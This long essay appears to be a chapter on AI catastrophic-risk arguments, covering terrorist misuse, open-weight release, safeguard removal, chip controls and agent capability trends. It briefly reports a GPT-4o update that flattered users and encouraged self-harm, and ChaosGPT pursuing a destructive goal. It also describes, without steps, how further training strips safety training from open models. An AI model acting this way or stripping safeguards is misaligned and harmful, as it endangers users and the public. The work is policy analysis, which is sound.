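Kallenborn and Ackerman also count superintelligence among the weapons terrorists could use in an existential attack, though they put the immediate risk at zero because nobody had built one. Terrorists who had one could use it to take over society or exterminate humanity, and they could ignore everything researchers had learned about making it safe. They will probably fail to get one if it needs a huge data centre and rare skills, unless a radicalised scientist already works there, but they are much more likely to succeed if it needs only a laptop and an internet connection.

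Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". This conclusion is mostly about ability, which weakens it as an objection to Bengio. They grant that the motive exists and name AI among the advances that may lower the barriers considerably. Their standard for existential harm is also very high. An attack that killed a hundred million people might not meet it unless civilisation collapsed as well.

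### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other group to having both the motive and the means to cause mass destruction. It began as a religious organisation, but its leader, Shoko Asahara, became absorbed in apocalyptic literature and decided that Aum had to start the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The group turned to violence after it failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes.

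Few terrorist groups have had better resources than Aum Shinrikyo. It had thousands of members in Japan and more in Russia, including university-trained scientists, and probably had hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. It owned land and buildings where it could work in private for years. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. They killed thirteen people and injured thousands, but no war followed, and the police soon arrested the leaders.

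Aum fell short of its aim for several reasons. Its scientists lacked the practical skill needed to make a weapon, and its biological programme killed nobody. Secrecy made this worse, because the leaders trusted only a small circle with the work and could not ask outside experts for help. The subway attack was also rushed, because Aum's leaders expected the police to raid their compounds within days and hoped to disrupt the investigation.

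The case supports Kallenborn and Ackerman's scepticism about ability, since a rich organisation with its own laboratories fell far short of the apocalypse. It is less reassuring about groups, because most of Aum's members had joined a religion and knew nothing about the weapons. Asahara could use the organisation and confide in a few members, without having to find thousands of people who wanted a world war. Anyone who runs a company, a laboratory or an army unit might be able to do the same.

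### Could an agent replace the accomplices?

A rough calculation shows how much the need for accomplices reduces the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause one, or about 8,000 people worldwide, and that each of them knows 1,000 others. If these people are scattered at random, each has about a one in a thousand chance of knowing another, so only about eight of the 8,000 know a possible accomplice. If the plan needs two accomplices, the expected number of people who know enough others falls to about 0.004.

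Each necessary accomplice therefore cuts the number of possible attackers by a factor of a thousand or more. An AI agent that could do one accomplice's work would undo that reduction. The number of possible attackers would then rise by about the same factor as Bengio's proposed thousandfold restriction on access would lower it.

People with rare beliefs look for each other, and the internet has made this much easier, so they are not scattered at random. Even before AI, the protection was probably weaker than the calculation suggests, so the agent would add less risk.

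An agent could do more of the work in some attacks than in others. It could in principle carry out all of an attack on software, which consists of reading, writing and running code. An attack with a germ or a bomb also needs someone to obtain, handle and transport materials. An agent could advise on these steps or, as Bengio suggested, pay people who did not know what they were helping with. Aum's staff failed, so a lone attacker would need more than the equivalent of that staff. Aum's experience also suggests that advice would have to be very good to make up for missing practical skill.

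Accomplices can also endanger the plan. They may lose their nerve, tell a friend or go to the police, and each new member adds to the risk. An AI agent has no friends or family to tell, but a model that a company runs can refuse to help, as ChaosGPT's second agent did in 2023, and the company can read the conversation and report it. An agent is safer than a human accomplice only if its user has a model that lacks working safeguards and that nobody else can monitor.

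Some evidence suggests that chatbots already provide part of the help that attackers used to get from people. Islamic State's "virtual planners" were members in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers abroad on social media and urged them to carry out attacks. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told the German broadcaster DW that lone attackers now turn to ChatGPT and similar systems for some of this support, but that he did not think AI had replaced human helpers.

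### The groups that Hendrycks and colleagues named

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in June 2023 that several sizeable groups might want to release AI agents to cause harm, beginning with sociopaths and psychopaths, who make up around 3 per cent of the population. That would be about 240 million people, 30,000 times as many as one in a million. But the 3 per cent figure measures a personality trait, roughly a lack of empathy and remorse, not an intention to cause harm. Most people with the trait presumably want money, status or an easy life, all of which they would lose in a global catastrophe. Some of the most dangerous people may also not have the trait, since a negative utilitarian who wants to end all life is motivated, at least in theory, by compassion.

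They also mentioned seemingly stable people with no history of violence who suddenly go on a shooting spree. There are far fewer of these people, but they are more relevant because they have shown that they will kill strangers. Screening customers with background checks would also fail to identify them.

Another group was people who lose their livelihoods to automation and want revenge. Some evidence about the targets of such anger came in April 2026. *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes two incidents from that month. A 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note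 reading "No Data Centers". In both cases the attackers targeted people they apparently blamed for AI. The suspect in the Altman case had warned online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction, and someone with that fear is very unlikely to release a rogue agent.

Hendrycks and colleagues were also concerned about people who mean well. They expected some users to become attached to AI companions and demand that the companions be given freedom. They also warned about "accelerationism", the view that AI should be developed as fast as possible, with no limits on building or spreading it. They called this view alarmingly common among leading researchers and technology leaders, but they cited no survey. They only quoted three people, who were mostly talking about AI succeeding humans.

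Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, supposedly thinks that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs and that insisting on human control is "speciesist". This account of his views comes from a book by Max Tegmark, who disagrees with them. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted in a 2020 documentary that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" in the long run, and said that this is okay because they are part of a larger process.

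Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, went furthest. Hendrycks and colleagues quote him as calling superintelligence an achievement "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". The full post, which their reference list reproduces, is still grand but milder than the shortened version. In it, Sutton says the *significance* of the achievement lies beyond these things, and he also calls it an achievement of the humanities. In a later talk, though, he said that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

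None of the three proposed giving an AI a destructive goal, but a researcher who thinks succession is inevitable and acceptable may be less careful to keep control of a powerful system, or may release one without safeguards. In Bengio's formula, this raises PC, the chance that someone makes an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned, more than PB, the chance that someone orders a catastrophe. Even a few such people would matter because, unlike a random psychopath, they may already work with the most capable systems.

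### Putting a number on it

Ordinary surveys are much too small to show how many people want humanity to end. If none of 1,000 respondents supports extinction, the pollster can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above about 0.3 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million responses with no supporters. In any survey that did find supporters, some would be joking or have misread the question. Others might be members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who would like humanity to disappear but, as Torres notes, reject violence and coercion.

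The historical record gives a different kind of estimate. If we generously assume that one person in the world makes a serious attempt to destroy humanity each year, the annual rate is one in eight billion people. The table compares the number of attackers to expect each year at this rate, at one in a million, and at 3 per cent, which would be the rate if every psychopath wanted to destroy humanity.

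| Share of people who would try each year | 100,000 people with access | 10 million people with access | Everyone has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in eight billion | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 10 | 8,000 |
| 3 per cent | 3,000 | 300,000 | 240 million |

The bottom row plainly does not describe human behaviour. The real uncertainty is between the other two rows, which differ by a factor of 8,000. If ten million people were able to act, there would be one attacker about every 800 years at the top row's rate and ten a year at the middle row's.

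The record of attempts probably understates how many people would want to cause mass destruction, because people seldom attempt what they believe is impossible, and nobody can count the people this deterred. ChaosGPT appeared six days after the software that made it possible, and its maker may not have been serious. As better tools make an attempt more like typing a sentence, it takes less determination, so a larger share of people are likely to try. But someone who types that sentence on a whim may give up at the first obstacle.

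### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Since 2025, police and prosecutors have described cases in which violent people used AI while preparing an attack. The most revealing about motive is the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The bomber, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus, died in the explosion, which injured several people and destroyed the clinic's building but did not damage any embryos.

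The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025) attributes the attack to "pro-mortalism" and anti-natalism, which it summarises as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that non-existence is best. This is very close to the strong negative utilitarianism that Kallenborn and Ackerman had found only in philosophy less than two years earlier. Bartkus was willing to die and held a belief that applied to everyone alive, so he came nearer than most attackers to meeting both of Torres's conditions. But he attacked one clinic, and we can't tell from the case whether he would have chosen a larger target if he could have reached one.

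The Bartkus case is more informative about accomplices. Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus used it to research explosives. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, of Washington state, with shipping him large quantities of chemicals, and said the two men had experimented together in Bartkus's garage. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that they met in fringe online forums through their shared opposition to human procreation. No court will test the charges against Park, because he died in custody a few weeks later (Straight Arrow News, *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*). If the allegations are true, a man with a very rare belief found a like-minded accomplice online, and still needed that accomplice's help with the physical work even though he had a chatbot to answer his questions.

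Other cases have more familiar motives. *Beyond Misuse* lists several from 2025, including the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, a planned knife attack on an Israeli police station, and a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. The 16-year-old suspect in Pirkkala allegedly used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto before attacking three girls. According to the article, it is unclear whether AI let any of these people do something they could not have done otherwise, or was just one more research tool.

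The number of cases has grown since. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In one, a Montreal teenager arrested in August 2026 allegedly planned to attack a school. Groups use chatbots too. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

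The evidence about what the chatbots contributed is often poor. Eight victims died in an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. That September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Other claims come from a lawsuit and a campaign report, which each argue for one side. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it aided violent acts, and the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety blames chatbots for making mass shootings worse. KFBK News Radio's *AI Report* (2026) notes that Everytown cites a case at Florida State University.

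Even a complete list of these cases would not show that AI makes people violent or that more people now want to kill. Chatbots are now an ordinary way to look things up, so some attackers would use one anyway, as earlier attackers used search engines. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the terrorist threat was persistent but broadly stable, with jihadists still the main concern, though the boundaries between ideologies were blurring. ABC News' *EU warns of new menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026) reports an EU warning about young people online who seek violent thrills. That trend could matter more for Bengio's premise than the number of jihadists, because someone who wants violence for its own sake has no cause that a catastrophe would ruin.

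The cases do show that people who intend to kill will ask an AI for help, even when a company runs it and may keep a record of the conversation. Tegmark was therefore right when he guessed in the Munk Debate that mass shooters would turn to AI. His further claim, that many of them would use a superintelligence to kill as many people as possible, remains untested. Most of the attackers whose aims are known chose particular victims, such as a clinic, a police station or the girls at one school, which suggests that their hatred had limits, although the Columbine bombs show that this isn't true of every attacker.

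The attackers in these accounts also pursued their goals themselves, asking a chatbot questions and then doing the rest, as Karnofsky had imagined the user of a tool would. None of the accounts describes an attacker who gave an agent the whole goal and let it work, as the maker of ChaosGPT did. The 2023 argument is about that kind of use.

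## 2023 and 2024: open models and the difficulty of restricting access

Most of the attackers in these cases used ChatGPT or a similar service. A company's control over its service protects the public only if attackers cannot get an equally capable model some other way. Bengio's fifth premise is that many people will be able to get one.

### Four ways to get a model

A malicious person who wants a capable model can use a hosted service, download open weights, steal a developer's weights or train a model from scratch.

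| Route | Cost | Skill | Main barrier | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a hosted service | From less than a cent per request | Typing | Safeguards and account checks | A recent model that the developer watches |
| Download open weights | Nothing to copy, tens of dollars an hour to run the largest | Little for small models, more for large ones | Hardware | A somewhat older model that nobody watches |
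| Steal weights | Unknown, probably high | Expert hacking, or a job at the company | The developer's security | The newest model, without outside filters |
| Train a model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading one | A team of rare specialists | Chips, power, money and staff | Whatever the budget buys |

A hosted service is the easiest way to use a model. It is also the hardest to abuse for long, because the developer can see every request. But some companies let customers train a hosted model further, which can override its safeguards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

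Open model weights are free to download, but running them may cost money. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. But to run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of specialised chips. High-end chips have roughly 80 to 290 gigabytes each, so the weights alone fill between 4 and 13 of them. A machine with that many chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, though people can rent one by the hour.

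For this reason Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced groups. But they note that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which saves everyone else the work. Ordinary users would then need only the hardware, or a company willing to rent it to them without asking questions.

A thief might get a model that the developer has not yet released. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), identified about 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, some that amateurs could carry out and others that only governments could. Barnett adds that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many machines, all of which the company has to guard.

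According to Barnett, training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips and the kind of researchers that only a few companies employ. A lone attacker can't do it, and a group that tried would have trouble hiding it.

People can switch between these routes, so a barrier on one may achieve less than it seems to. If account checks turn away 900 of 1,000 malicious customers, but 800 of those 900 then download an open model that is good enough for their purpose, the checks have stopped only 100 people.

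### From a leak to a policy

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta had trained the largest model on 2,048 specialised chips for about three weeks. The weights for all four came to roughly 220 gigabytes, which takes about five hours to download over a fast home connection.

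The leak probably came from someone with approved access rather than from a break-in at Meta, so a policy of trusting selected researchers failed within days. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version of the model running on a laptop, and a group at Stanford University had turned the same version into a passable chatbot for less than $600. The June paper by Hendrycks and colleagues includes a fictional story about a very similar leak. In the story, a biotechnology company gives its model to approved researchers, the model leaks within weeks, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus.

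In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, which most companies could download and use commercially, and a year later it released a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, close in ability to the best closed models of the time. The French company Mistral and several Chinese companies also published model weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which let independent researchers study a model near the frontier, and OpenAI released open weights of its own that August. Bengio's May 2023 forecast that hackers would have free models to work with came true within months.

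### Safeguards after release

Researchers found in 2023 that people with a model's weights could cheaply remove its safeguards. In a statement for Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI, Bengio wrote that safe AI "can easily be made unsafe or rerouted for misuse".

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems. Anyone who runs a model can switch off the filters around it. Safety training inside the model is harder to remove, but enough further training can undo it in any model, so developers can only hope to make removing it difficult. According to the paper, people have already altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing before release how dangerous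 it became after malicious further training.

The most promising defence is for developers to remove dangerous material, such as certain parts of biology, from the training text before they train the model. The model then never learns the material, so users have no suppressed knowledge to restore. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences, and cite studies in which it did not harm performance on unrelated tasks.

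Filtering training data has limits, though. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew nothing about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answer. Filtering out hacking knowledge is also awkward, because people who defend computers need much of the same knowledge as attackers. An attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss had little effect.

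*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions why filtered models had resisted tampering unusually well in earlier experiments. Researchers had assumed that the missing knowledge was the reason, but the paper reproduces much of the same resistance in an unfiltered model with few resources, and concludes that filtering may add little or none of its own. If that is right, filtering would still help against casual users, since the model starts out without the knowledge, but it would be a weak barrier to determined ones.

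*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open weights, describes methods for making safeguards tamper-resistant as early-stage and technically demanding. It also notes that people still jailbreak heavily protected closed models, but the developer of a closed model can still withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with the larger version of its open-weight model gpt-oss, which Casper and colleagues say people download more than three million times a month.

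### Uranium, weights and chips

In his June FAQ, Bengio compared AI with nuclear technology and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked supporters of open-source AI how they felt about open-source nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows how differently the two technologies spread.

The basic principles of the atomic bomb have been public since 1945, and the main obstacle for terrorists is getting the material. A government can weigh its highly enriched uranium and notice if 25 kilograms are missing, which is roughly the amount international inspectors consider enough for a bomb. The thief could make only one bomb from that amount, and the danger would end if the police recovered it.

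Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. Every copy works as well as the original, and one copy can supply any number of people. Even if a stolen hard drive is recovered, other copies may remain, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone. Bengio was therefore right that access to AI is harder to control once a model exists.

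But weights are useless without a computer, and computers are much more like uranium. Barnett observes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, using equipment and memory from a handful of suppliers, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, a training run on 100,000 of them needs 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Inspectors could find a site like that from its power lines or from satellite pictures, but those methods wouldn't reveal a machine with ten chips, which draws about as much power as three or four electric kettles.

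A government can therefore count chips to learn who can train a leading model, but not who is running a copy of one. Counting chips can also limit the scale of an attack, because someone with ten chips may be able to run dozens of copies of an agent at once, but not the millions that some of the worst scenarios require, unless the agent can steal computing power. Barnett concludes that to keep a dangerous model from spreading, a government should prevent its training, because controlling every machine able to run it would be much harder.

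Barnett also thinks this opportunity is closing. Smugglers move chips without leaving records, smaller countries are buying more chips, and researchers keep publishing ways to spread one training run across many small sites. Better training methods also weaken chip controls, because developers need fewer chips each year to reach the same level of ability.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

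Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They put the results of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability, *C*, and assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the amount of computation used in training and *b* represents the quality of the methods. Meta had trained several sizes of Llama with the same methods, so differences between those sizes gave an estimate of *k*, about 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. For the same capability, the computation a developer needs therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

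If training efficiency improves sixfold each year and computing prices stay the same, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $460,000 in three years ($100 million ÷ 6³). Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. But the estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of about threefold.

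| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost of the same capability after three years | Time until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | Never |
| 3 times | $3.7 million | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | $460,000 | 5.1 years |
| 50 times | $800 | 2.4 years |

These figures cover one successful training run by people who already know the improved methods. They leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and an amateur would have more failed experiments. The calculation also assumes that better methods help small projects as much as large ones, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the gains depend strongly on the scale of computation, and that much of the measured progress may have come from companies training bigger models. If so, a group with $460,000 would probably train a worse model than the old $100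 million one.

Meanwhile, the best models keep improving, because leading companies use the same better methods and also spend more. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would provide about 0.3 of that even if nobody used more computing power. The group that reproduces the old model for $460,000 is therefore three years behind, a gap of 1.65 units, or about three times the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

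The protection a three-year delay gives depends on the attack. If defenders only need better AI than the attacker, as LeCun assumed, an old capability becomes less dangerous as it spreads. But if AI with a certain level of ability can design a germ that nobody can stop, it will be just as dangerous in three years, when far more people can afford it.

Few attackers would need to train their own model, since open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only months. Limiting training is useful mainly because it also limits what others can later publish or steal.

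### The dispute over open release

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote that they expected some highly capable models would soon be too risky to publish, at least at first. They accepted that openness lets outsiders find faults, speeds up research and gives more people influence over the technology. Openness had worked well for ordinary software because developers can publish a fix when somebody finds a flaw. But a model's developer may not know how to remove a dangerous ability, and people who want to misuse an old copy will not install the new one. Seger and colleagues proposed getting many of the benefits of openness in other ways, including gradual release, privileged access for researchers and auditors, and more public involvement in decisions about AI.

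Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied to this kind of argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that the proper measure is marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. Instructions from an open model for writing a fraudulent email, for example, matter only if they make fraud easier or more common than it was with search engines and closed models. They added that an assessment should also consider how well existing defences work and how easily society could adapt to the new threat.

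When Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that most had not measured the added risk. They considered the evidence stronger for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Casper and colleagues later supported this view, reporting that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

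Marginal risk is the right measure for comparing two policies, but it can mislead when developers apply it to one release at a time. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than those already available, but once published it becomes part of the baseline for the next. Fifteen releases that each raised the risk by 5 per cent would double it, even if none looked alarming on its own. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk but advise developers to review the cumulative trend as well. They recommend a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model has to consider what the model could do after someone alters it.

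The main disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted developers to show that a model posed minimal risk of catastrophe before publishing its weights. Kapoor and colleagues thought that people who wanted restrictions should show that open weights added risk. When the evidence is poor, nearly every powerful model stays closed under the first rule and open under the second. The first rule is easier to reverse, because a company can publish weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. The second preserves benefits that people already enjoy, including independent safety research and AI that a hospital can run without sending its records to another company.

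The two camps agree on many of the technical questions. Bengio, Hendrycks and Seger helped write Casper and colleagues' paper alongside Bommasani and several of his 2024 co-authors.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises the president, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which also assessed open models by their marginal risk. The agency found the evidence insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions on future models. It recommended that the government build the ability to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

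In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, and be able to shut a model down. Publishers of open weights objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, and legislators narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it.

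Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The falling cost of training gives this objection some force. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, a developer could match a model that only just met the bill's $100 million threshold for about $460,000 three years later, and the law would not cover the newer model. But a cost threshold does cover most new general abilities when they first appear, and a regulator who has examined the expensive version knows what to expect from the cheap ones. Newsom's objection therefore supports adding rules for small models more than it supports having none for large ones.

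### Bengio's proposals and the concentration of power

Bengio's proposals in 2023 went much further than SB 1047. In his May post, he wrote that banning autonomy for powerful systems, "say beyond the abilities of GPT-4", would be a good start. The ban would require an international treaty. He thought the United States, China and Russia might sign one because a rogue AI would threaten them all, just as the fear of nuclear war had led Washington and Moscow to negotiate.

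In June he added that developers should not publish the weights or code of general systems that people could turn into weapons, or some of the engineering tricks behind them. He said that neutral international organisations would ideally develop such systems, and suggested a combination of CERN (the European physics laboratory) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (which inspects nuclear sites).

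*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), his July statement to the Senate, proposes that only licensed people and organisations have access to trained models above a certain level of ability and to their source code. Bengio compares this to aviation, where very few people may fly a passenger jet and airlines select them for skill and trustworthiness. He also proposes that governments register any model trained with more than a set amount of computation.

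These measures depend on one another. A ban on autonomy does little if people can download the model, because anyone can write a wrapper at home that makes it act autonomously. Keeping weights private is not enough if another company can train an equivalent model and publish it, so regulators also need to know who has enough chips to train one. The measures must also cover every country able to train such a model, since a single country outside them could publish weights for everyone else. No government adopted the ban on autonomy, and companies now sell agents far more capable than GPT-4.

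The most serious objection to restricting access is that it would give enormous power to whoever kept access. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended restrictions, including customer checks and controlled access through cloud services. But they warned that keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority could easily go too far and help entrench a totalitarian regime. A government with advanced AI could watch its population without millions of willing officials. It might also last longer than earlier dictatorships, because the AI would remain after the dictator died.

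Suppose restrictions leave 1,000 people in control of the strongest systems, and each year one in 1,000 of them would try to use the systems to seize power. The chance of at least one attempt is 63 per cent a year, the same as the chance of at least one attacker when a million people have access and one in a million wants a catastrophe. The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, but people who reach such positions may well want power more than most people do. They would also have far more power than a lone attacker with a downloaded model.

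In September, Bengio (2023) conceded in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that licences and limits on open-source release could harm democracy by concentrating power in a few companies. He proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, mostly publicly funded but independent of any single government. They would build safe AI to defend people against rogue systems, share discoveries with one another and keep their defensive methods secret from everyone else. Their rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. If one country became a dictatorship, or one laboratory lost control of a system, the others would have AI of similar strength.

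A network of laboratories spreads power, but it also gives thieves more targets. If each laboratory had a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, five that shared their best models would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one theft a year. Bengio wanted the laboratories to be highly secure, and they would need to be, because a thief who copied the weights from any one of them would have the best model in the world.

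## 2024 to 2026: agents become capable

How much a thief or a customer gains from a model depends on what the model can do when run in a loop. In the spring of 2023, models run this way could do very little. Today's wrappers look much like Auto-GPT, and many are simpler. The models inside them have changed far more, because developers began training them to act.

### Training a model to act

GPT-4 had learned mostly from text and from people's ratings of its answers, so Auto-GPT had to give it a page of English explaining what an agent does. From 2024, developers added a long stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned through this training to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek published its own method with R1 in January 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI said it had used the same kind of training to teach its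 o3 model how and when to use tools such as web search and Python.

For a software agent, one round of this training goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a broken program and keeps back a set of tests that the repaired program must pass.
2. The model makes, say, 16 separate attempts. Each one is a full run of the loop, in which the model reads files, changes them, runs the program and looks at the errors.
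3. Ordinary software runs the tests and gives each attempt a score of 1 or 0.
4. The training program adjusts the model's weights so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely, and those in the worse attempts less likely.

DeepSeek's method compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. If 4 of 16 attempts in a group pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The method then divides both by the spread of the scores. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that the model sometimes completes, and a quick way to tell when it has.

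Because the score applies to the whole attempt, training also strengthens habits that help indirectly, such as rereading an error message or testing a change before moving on. These habits let an agent repair its mistakes, which matters a lot in long tasks, where errors compound. Auto-GPT's prompt told the model to criticise its own work, which was meant to produce these habits, but a trained agent does much of this without being told.

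### The wrapper shrinks

SWE-bench, a programming test, shows how much of an agent's work the model itself now does. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, introduced it in October 2023. It consists of 2,294 real problems that users had reported in open-source Python software. For each one, an agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The best model in their first results solved about 2 per cent.

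In April 2024 the same group released SWE-agent, an elaborate wrapper that had its own commands for viewing, searching and editing files and rejected edits with syntax errors. On a subset of the problems, GPT-4 solved 18 per cent with this wrapper and 11 per cent with an ordinary command line, so a good wrapper still made a large difference in 2024.

In July 2025 the group released mini-SWE-agent. The part that runs the agent is about 100 lines of Python, roughly the length of BabyAGI. The model has no special tools. It writes one command at a time, and the program runs each command and adds the output to the conversation until the model submits its work. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent solved about 65 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness. The full SWE-agent solved about 67 per cent with the same model.

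Changing the model made far more difference than changing the wrapper. With the short wrapper, the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 22 per cent of the same 500 problems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released a year later, solved about 74 per cent. Some of that gain may not be real, because newer models had seen some of the solutions during training. This was one reason OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in early 2026. The comparison between wrappers doesn't have this problem, because both used the same model.

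Newer models also need fewer special commands for ordinary office work, because they can operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model, released in 2026, scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, and took roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took roughly 75 minutes.

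### Time horizons

The most widely used measure of progress in agents comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50 per cent time horizon: the length of task, in the time a human expert typically needs, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes. An agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

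P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the horizon and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the probability is one half.

A horizon of two hours measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long the agent works. The agent usually finishes several times faster.

| Model | Reported | 50% time horizon |
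|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2025, for a model of March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its tasks over time, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which updated the measure with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

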